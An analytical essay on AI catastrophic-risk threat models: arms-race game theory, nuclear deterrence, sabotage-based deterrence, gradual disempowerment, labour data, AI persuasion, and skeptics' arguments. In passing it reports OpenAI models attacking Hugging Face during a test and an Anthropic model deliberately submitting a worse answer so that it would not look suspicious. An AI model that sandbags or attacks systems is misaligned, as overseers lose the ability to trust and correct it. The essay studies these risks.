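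The third danger is losing control of the AI. Rushed developers have less time for safety research, more reason for secrecy and more temptation to loosen restraints. If many groups can build superintelligence, the least careful may decide the outcome for everyone.

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing yet. They do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of those in the nuclear arms race, and they attribute much of the talk of a race to Americans, many of them in the technology industry. Public behavior is weak evidence about secret plans, as they partly acknowledge. But if they are right, American policy meant to win a race could start one.

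### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In the same collection, James Fearon of Stanford University argues that the prize is much smaller than people assume. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea, with 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. Greater wealth or better drones would not change this. To do so, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

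Even a very reliable first strike would probably fail to destroy all of a large nuclear arsenal. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.995% chance against each weapon. The attacker could not rehearse the operation, and the defender could add decoys or move submarines into inland lakes. The calculation above treats each weapon separately, so it leaves out cyberattacks on the command system, which might disable many weapons at once. Fearon proposes disconnecting command systems from outside networks much more thoroughly, and he expects most damage from such attacks to be temporary.

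A perfect defense looks no easier. Missiles can change course at random, and no amount of intelligence can predict random changes. If a defense did stop every missile, a state could still smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people guessing at a superintelligence's methods to gorillas guessing at ours. This is a fair warning against confidence. But if superintelligence might do anything at all, nobody can plan for it. Fearon points out that racing toward it would make little sense either, because no institution, including one's own government, could be trusted with such power. The work on coups gives some support to this concern about trust.

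I would put the weak point elsewhere, in timing.

Countermeasures such as submarines take years to build. A state with only months to respond might choose quicker but more dangerous ones, such as hiding bombs abroad or automating launch. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers, and that fear of a first strike could make an intense crisis worse. He says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own. He gives good reasons not to race for a decisive weapon, but they reduce the danger only if leaders believe them.

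Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the most dangerous period is the long one in which nobody knows what their rivals' AI can do. A faster, more open race might therefore be safer. But races encourage secrecy, so speed and openness could be hard to combine.

### When racing is the better choice

A simple game with invented scores shows how these arguments fit together. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower AI, worth 70 points to each. If only one races, it wins and gets 100, while the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and the contest takes 10 points from each, so each gets 40 on average.

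We next add a chance that racing leads to a loss of control, which leaves both states with a final score of −100 regardless of which one caused it. The chance doubles if both race. The table gives one state's expected score for different levels of risk from a single racer.

| What the two states do | No risk | 10% risk | 20% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
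| It races, rival holds back | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| It holds back, rival races | 0 | −10 | −20 | −25 |
| Both race | 40 | 12 | −16 | −30 |

With no shared risk, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, and 40 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 40, although both would have preferred the 70 they would get by holding back. A 10% risk lowers the payoff from racing, but racing is still the better choice. At 20%, each state does best by copying the other, so both can hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. At 25%, holding back is better even if the rival races.

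With these scores, the changes come at 15% and about 22%, but the thresholds depend heavily on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. If they score it −1,000, racing stops being dominant at under 3%. If they score it 0, no worse than losing, racing remains the better answer to a racing rival even at 25%. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear this attitude and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control." By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the risk of catastrophe during the development of the atomic bomb at three in a million.

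If nuclear weapons protect the loser, as Fearon argues, winning might be worth 75 and losing 60. Racing against a rival that also races then yields 57.5, less than the 60 from holding back, even with no risk of losing control. The game leaves out a lot, including companies that want to race whatever their government prefers. But it shows that two governments could agree about the technology and still choose differently because one fears defeat more.

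### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using threats to change the scores. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AI systems doing AI research without people. In the game, if sabotage always stopped a lone racer, racing would waste money and gain nothing.

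MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing a red line, and others must be able to see the line and explain it clearly. The threatening state must have both the means and the will to act. The punishment must outweigh what the deterred state would gain, and that state must care about costs and benefits.

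MIRI thinks the proposal has a problem from the start, because AI takes over research gradually and no single day marks when the line is crossed. Sabotage may also only cause delay, since developers can restart from saved copies of their models. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If delay isn't enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, its rivals have to threaten something worse, which brings the scheme closer to ordinary war.

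Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the final run to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for others to intervene. Finally, they say critics blame their plan for dangers that any race would create. This last reply is persuasive, because states probably will spy on and sabotage each other's AI whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it, and agreed warnings would be better than surprise.

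It is less clear that the result would be stable. The threat depends on rivals seeing each other's progress, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the plan assumes. The threat also depends on rivals having a motive to carry it out. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (IAPS) starts from the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China's leaders agree with Fearon instead, they have little reason to risk a war over a data center.

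According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the plan also requires the leading projects to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the technology, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. But better defenses against thieves also shut out foreign saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, warns that if the projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

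## Testing the claim that human influence could erode gradually

People could lose power over their future without a coup, a war or a disobedient AI. Kapp's coup failed because he needed civil servants and workers. Elected governments and ordinary companies also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers, staff and customers, which gives them a practical reason to treat people well. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, even if nobody intends it to.

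AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this threat model "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes their scenario as a drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests and people find they can't reverse it. Better alignment alone would not prevent this drift, because the AI may do exactly what its users ask, and the harm comes from what companies, governments and voters choose to ask for.

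### How one sensible decision leads to another

Suppose an accounting firm's rival starts using AI for routine audits and cuts its prices by a third. The firm does the same and stops hiring trainees. A few years later it lets AI choose its clients, because the AI's choices have been more profitable than the partners'. Each step is reasonable, and refusing any of them could put the firm out of business. But once most firms have done this, more of the country's income goes to the owners of AI and less to people who work, so companies have less reason to make what those people want.

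A government could step in, but its own incentives change too. Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 in wages taxed at 30% and 40 in profits taxed at 15%. The government collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits, or 24 in all. If AI moves 20 from wages to profits, revenue drops to 21 just when more people need help. If AI also makes the economy 50% larger, bringing wages back to 60 and profits to 90, revenue rises to 31.5 and the budget problem disappears. But wages now supply 57% of revenue instead of 75%, so the government has more to lose by upsetting AI companies.

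Voters could object only if they learn what is happening. If most of them get their news from an AI assistant, and their representative uses another AI to summarize their letters, a complaint that both systems leave out may never become a public issue. The companies that sell the assistants also have a stake in the outcome. Each area therefore makes the others less able to correct it as they normally would. Displaced workers turn to the government, which depends on AI companies for revenue, and voters learn about both through those companies' products.

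Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make such shifts measurable by asking which groups can settle a decision if they agree. For example, AI systems that always vote alike might replace the members of a nine-member board one at a time. If the board decides by majority, the five people left after four replacements can still pass anything they agree on. The fifth replacement looks as small as the others, but it lets the AI systems pass anything without the remaining people.

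People can also keep every decision-making position and still lose influence if AI decides which options reach them. When AI cuts 200 job applicants to five and a manager interviews all five, the manager makes the final choice but has no say over the other 195. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux considers this the subtlest way for people to lose influence and points out that they wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

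### What has happened to jobs so far

If economies were ceasing to need people, employment figures should be among the first to change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed American payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in other occupations. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

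AI may not be the whole cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. But the declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that didn't use it, measuring each against its own earlier trend. By late 2025 the adopters had fallen about 11% below trend relative to the others, again through reduced hiring. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to affect the national figures. The paper doesn't claim that AI caused the gap, since the same strategy may shape both a firm's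 decision to use AI and its hiring plans. Banque de France's *Generative AI* also reports fewer permanent contracts for young people in exposed occupations, but no significant difference in total employment at firms that use AI intensively.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in American unemployment. Recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Their result is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a shop job is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed.

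US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). This is strong evidence against mass displacement so far, but weaker evidence that demand for workers is healthy, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and an aging workforce and lower immigration hold unemployment down.

The speed of job losses would make a large difference. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year. Employers could then cut 30% of an occupation's jobs over 12 years without dismissing anyone, though young people would be unable to enter it. If employers cut the same share in three years, retirement would cover only 7.5% and they would have to dismiss the other 22.5%. Income-tax receipts would fall within months, and legislatures usually take longer than that to agree on a new tax.

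### Persuasion and fabricated evidence

People can correct a bad policy only if they can find out that it is bad. AI might undermine this by persuading them of falsehoods or by making real evidence look fake.

AI is now more persuasive in conversation than the best people researchers have tested against it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI beat professional canvassers and championship debaters even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity. Its advantage came largely from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

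*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports British experiments in which a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message. For one model, those figures imply that a conversation moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and about four of those points remained a month later.

However, the people in these studies had agreed to discuss a political question. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to hidden influence. For eight weeks, an AI assistant looked for openings to argue about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of a single open conversation. Hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 21 points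 for the open conversation.

This may help explain why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although every political campaign can buy it. That finding isn't conclusive, because covert campaigns are hard to detect, but a superhuman debater has little influence over people who don't want a debate.

AI persuasion doesn't automatically favor the truth either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Developers who choose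 to can therefore prevent much of this harm.

Fabricated evidence can do damage even when nobody believes it, because a guilty politician can dismiss a real recording as AI-generated. The political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested this with more than 15,000 American adults. Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common. If people stop trusting video, the excuse may start to work against video too.

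### Infrastructure that people can no longer run

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The disruption was widespread because many organizations relied on one supplier, and it involved no attacker or AI. If several power companies balanced their grids with the same AI model, they would have the same weakness, because one flaw could affect them all at once.

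Technicians repaired many of the computers by hand because they still knew how, but that ability can fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics had AI. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop. But if skills do fade this way, an AI failure would do more harm each year, and people would find it harder to switch off a system they disliked.

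Reduced hiring of young people could add to this, because someone able to check an AI's audit in 2045 will probably need to have started as a trainee well before then.

### Whether people could stop the drift

The best objection to this threat model is that people don't have to be economically useful to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. People who lost their jobs to AI would still have their votes, and many would own houses or shares.

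Oil provides a partial test, because a government funded by oil depends less on its people's taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it still is. Strong institutions can apparently survive a government's reduced need for taxpayers if they are in place first. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, whom sufficiently advanced AI could replace.

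Ownership protects most people less than voting does. The richest 10% of American households hold nearly 90% of all household-owned shares, and property rights are secure only if the state enforces them.

The record of earlier automation is also somewhat reassuring. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, as workers moved into other jobs. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But earlier machines always left plenty of work that only people could do. An AGI cheaper than human labor would leave much less, so history is a better guide to AI that helps with some tasks than to AI that does nearly all of them.

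Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize, strike and vote, and he expects that serious social conflict could redirect the process. He adds that the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the AI arrives. He is right that societies rarely decline into ruin without resisting. But the strikers who brought down Kapp succeeded because he couldn't replace them. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

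### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report on internal discussions at Anthropic, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February for letting AI decide in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." AI executives were already defending human control in public when the report appeared.

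Defenders of delegation compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show AI drives more safely, insisting on human drivers leads to avoidable deaths, and they think the same will be true of curing diseases and preventing disasters. Rivals of Anthropic had spoken up for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had opposed a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that people should have agency over the future.

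On the day the article appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." Amodei distinguished AI that governs people from AI that performs a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

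The phrase "surrendering free will" overstated what Axios had found. Its article described giving up some decision-making power, and quoted Amodei as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge," even if AI would decide better. But his distinction doesn't answer the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence by handing over tasks. An AI that drafts a welfare agency's rules, ranks its claimants and answers their appeals is performing three tasks that together make up much of governing the agency. Wang's and Altman's statements also don't specify which tasks people should refuse to hand over.

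The comparison with self-driving cars works because nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, anyone can count them, and a driver can take back the wheel. People disagree about what a prison sentence or a national budget is for, so there is no measure comparable to an accident rate that could prove AI makes these decisions better.

### Telling disruption from a lasting loss of influence

A bad decade for workers would be ordinary disruption if people could still change course. One sign of this would be displaced young workers finding comparable jobs within a few years. It would be much more worrying if wages kept shrinking as a share of a growing economy while voters repeatedly elected governments that promised to reverse the decline but could not.

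Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people in institutions override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that staff are checking the AI less carefully or that the AI has improved. An agency could investigate by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many its staff catch, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans.

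The most direct test is to switch off an office's AI for a day. If the office works slowly but correctly, its staff could still take back the decisions. If nobody can explain the rules or finish a case, they probably couldn't, even with a perfectly obedient AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations check this capacity, and they note that no widely accepted measure of the erosion exists. Employment figures can't serve as one, because a fully staffed office may still approve whatever its software produces.

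## Weighing the case against alarm

Many people who know all four threat models still aren't alarmed. Some think AI will change society too slowly to overwhelm it. Others point out that nobody has observed the crucial mechanisms in these models, suspect that the fear benefits the companies selling AI, or remember earlier technologies that caused panic but not the harm people feared. A person can accept one of these objections and reject the rest, so each needs its own answer.

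### Whether slow adoption protects people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most developed case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is still a large claim. But a new AI method has no economic effect until someone turns it into a product and people reorganize their work around it. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

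Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most damage. They also think that people can keep control of AI through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and that companies that control their AI badly will lose customers.

This is a strong argument against the sudden replacement of most workers, and the employment figures so far fit it. It is weaker against threats that need few adopters. A hacker can use AI without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganize, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before there was a product to adopt. That attack contradicts the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's claim that risks arise mainly from deployment. The essay also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address the worry about coups and wars.

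The essay makes two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and that it will not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI beat professional canvassers and fundraisers weaken the idea behind the second prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. They don't refute the prediction itself, since people often give to charity willingly.

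In November 2026 the two restated their position with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research and plan to test for it regularly. But they still think the pace of change depends more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on capability, and that alignment can be only one defense among many.

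This is less of a retreat than it looks, because the 2025 essay already accepted that capabilities would probably keep increasing. But it treated the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant to AI's effects, and researchers who fully believed that would have little reason to watch for automated research. The two camps had also moved closer on policy. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) had recorded their agreement that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own or improve itself unmonitored.

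The skeptics' main evidence on self-improvement is an experiment from the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and money for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats and continued their work.

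Two papers is a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and several of the researchers admit they are known skeptics. Epoch AI ran a different test with a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper that the models had never seen. The models' best attempts produced 15% of the human technique's gains. OpenAI's own figures are mixed too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

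Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the work AI can do would speed up progress only a little. The effect depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes half of it a hundred times faster and the rest no faster, research goes about twice as fast (1 ÷ 0.505). If the share is 90%, research goes about nine times as fast (1 ÷ 0.109). METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times, is close to the first figure. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Skeptics answer that research judgment is the bottleneck, and the direct tests so far support them.

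### Whether anyone has observed the mechanisms

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares Good's and Bostrom's argument with the record up to November 2025. It finds no sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment, and concludes that the danger is speculative.

The central claim still stands. No AI system has kept improving itself without people setting the goals and judging the results. But Anthropic assessed the dangers of automated research in its August 2026 risk report, and outsiders have since checked that assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

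Several of the supporting claims now look weak. El Louadi saw no break in AI's smooth progress, but time horizons have since begun doubling faster, and OpenAI's pretraining error is falling about seven times as fast as before. El Louadi also treats shrinking gains on the MMLU exam, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, as a sign of diminishing returns, but leading models were already scoring near 90% and had little room to improve. ARC Prize reports that leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test it launched in March 2026, rose from under 1% to over 70% by November.

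Anthropic has since documented the model that submitted a worse answer because a perfect one might look suspicious. This is much less serious than plotting to seize power, but it is a small example of the strategic awareness that El Louadi said did not exist. El Louadi also claims, without a source, that catastrophic failure rates fall by orders of magnitude every year. Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" suggests the opposite.

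El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more skeptical. That is correct, but the effect is small. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the view that an explosion will follow once AI can do most AI research. If that view is right, there was perhaps a 95% chance of seeing no explosion by 2025, because AI couldn't yet do the research. If it is wrong, the chance was 100%. Sixty years without an explosion should then lower the 30% to about 29%.

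Confident statements about current AI can quickly become outdated. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. About a year later, the agents in Kirgis's experiment did all the engineering for two research projects. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Those researchers may still be right, since developers have changed their approaches as well as scaling them up.

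Newport writes that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away" and that bigger language models won't be nearly enough. Newport doesn't list the innovations, so nobody can tell whether one has arrived, and the claim is of little use to a legislator even if it's true.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who studies black holes, accepts that AI can now solve famous problems but doubts that it can invent new concepts. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman sees AI doing work like Abel's but asks how a system trained to raise a score could ever do what Galois did.

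A month after the essay, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The proof makes it harder to argue that AI can't do the hardest mathematics. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because a person guided the approach, the question dates from 1859, and a computer could check every step. It is also not evidence of a coming takeover, since a system can excel at proofs without having unintended aims.

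Klainerman also compares self-improving AI to artificial life. After seventy years, chemists can make many parts of a cell but can't assemble one that sustains itself. The comparison is a fair warning that working parts don't always make a working whole. But an AI company doesn't need a system that runs without people, since it benefits from each part of research it automates. Nor does a dangerous AI need to invent new theories as Galois did, since that skill isn't on Irving's list. Klainerman himself thinks failures of control matter "even without malicious intent."

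### Whether the fear serves the companies

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, sees talk of superintelligence as a way of holding power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that it presents the people building AI as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investment and little regulation. He also argues that it draws public attention away from warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs.

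O'Sullivan's own examples fit this poorly. One is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which placed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models. Companies that wanted minimal regulation would gain little from fear that led to rules aimed at them. El Louadi makes the opposite charge, that dominant companies use the fear to capture regulation and escape antitrust law. That is more plausible, and a good reason to examine who drafts a safety law and whom it exempts.

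Accusations of hype grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's heavily redacted report on faster research appeared about two weeks before an offering intended to value the company at $1.4 trillion. That is a reason to be cautious about the report, but the timing doesn't explain the results of Kirgis's and Epoch AI's tests, which involved other people and found real engineering ability alongside poor judgment.

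A speaker's motive is easier to judge when the warning costs them money. A chief executive who calls the product dangerously powerful risks little. Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic stock. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take the shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. These costs are good evidence that both men meant what they said, but not that either was right, and people who already feared AI may have been more likely to join these companies.

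Skeptics also have interests in this debate. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor. Butterick (2026), who dismisses science-fiction scenarios as "a vessel for fear" in *Big AI to humanity*, is a lawyer in eight lawsuits against AI companies. Butterick also considers a catastrophe from failed alignment, which is close to what alignment researchers fear, much more likely than one from a malignant machine. On the other side, oliviahelens suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

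Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since a 1955 funding proposal and that it lumps together unrelated technologies. This is a useful reminder to ask which system a warning concerns, but changing the term would not have reduced the damage done by the programs that broke into Hugging Face.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more to begin with.

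This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, in which the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It doesn't cover legislatures, where hearing time and budgets are limited, and reading a few headlines is different from living through September 2026. Counting bills and funding would help test the claim that lawmakers are neglecting workers or surveillance. Dismissing the subject also has a downside. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and so has ceded the debate to the right.

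### Whether earlier panics are a guide

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Some predictions about AI have also missed their deadlines. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but they did not exist by the end of 2023.

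Other warnings were right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public, and the United States took about seventy years to get rid of it. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. Some warnings, such as those about the Y2K bug, are hard to classify, because few computers failed on January 1, 2000, but companies and governments had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

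Even if every past warning had been wrong, that would be weaker evidence against new warnings than it seems. If 20 independent warnings had all been wrong, the true share of correct warnings could still be as high as 14%, since a run of 20 misses would then happen about 5% of the time. For human extinction, any record of how warnings turned out can include only false ones, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

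People who fear superintelligence are also selective about history, and they often cite conquests. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with its own army. These cases show that a small, better-organized group can take over a much larger society, sometimes by making itself useful first. But a list of successful conquests leaves out the failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards into Florida, and four survived. Disease and local allies also contributed greatly to the Spanish victories in Mexico and Peru.

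Each kind of comparison omits the feature that the other side considers decisive. The comparison with electricity leaves out the possibility that a technology could try to avoid inspection or help design its successor. Pizarro's conquest of the Incas is also an imperfect comparison, because AI developers build their systems and can test and retrain them before release. A comparison is most useful when it shares the mechanism in question. For example, electrification is a good guide to how fast offices will change, but the East India Company is a better guide to what can happen when a government lets an outsider collect its taxes.

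### What would change a reasonable mind

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to early 2026. They compared about 7,500 pairs of contradictory arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises where each disagreement began. Of these premises, 40.1% were beliefs about what causes what, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were claims about current facts and 11.1% were values. Factual claims made up 38.6% of all premises, so disagreements began with them only about half as often as one would expect from that share.

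One podcast's guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, is still helpful. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. They also disagree about whether the history of countermeasures, in which each new threat eventually meets a defense, applies when the first failure could be irreversible.

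Repeating Kirgis's experiment with newer models will help answer the factual question of whether agents can do open-ended research. But more data won't settle which history to compare AI with, how much the absence of a catastrophe should reassure anyone, or whether motives matter. Those are disputes about how to reason, and people can make progress on them only by spelling out what each view predicts.

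Some observations should make a skeptic more worried:

- The original authors accept an agent's paper in a repeat of Kirgis's experiment, or a model matches most of the human gains in Epoch AI's test.
- Research at an AI company keeps accelerating for another year, and outsiders can see the evidence that AI is the cause.
- An agent in ordinary use pursues an aim of its own for weeks and hides it.
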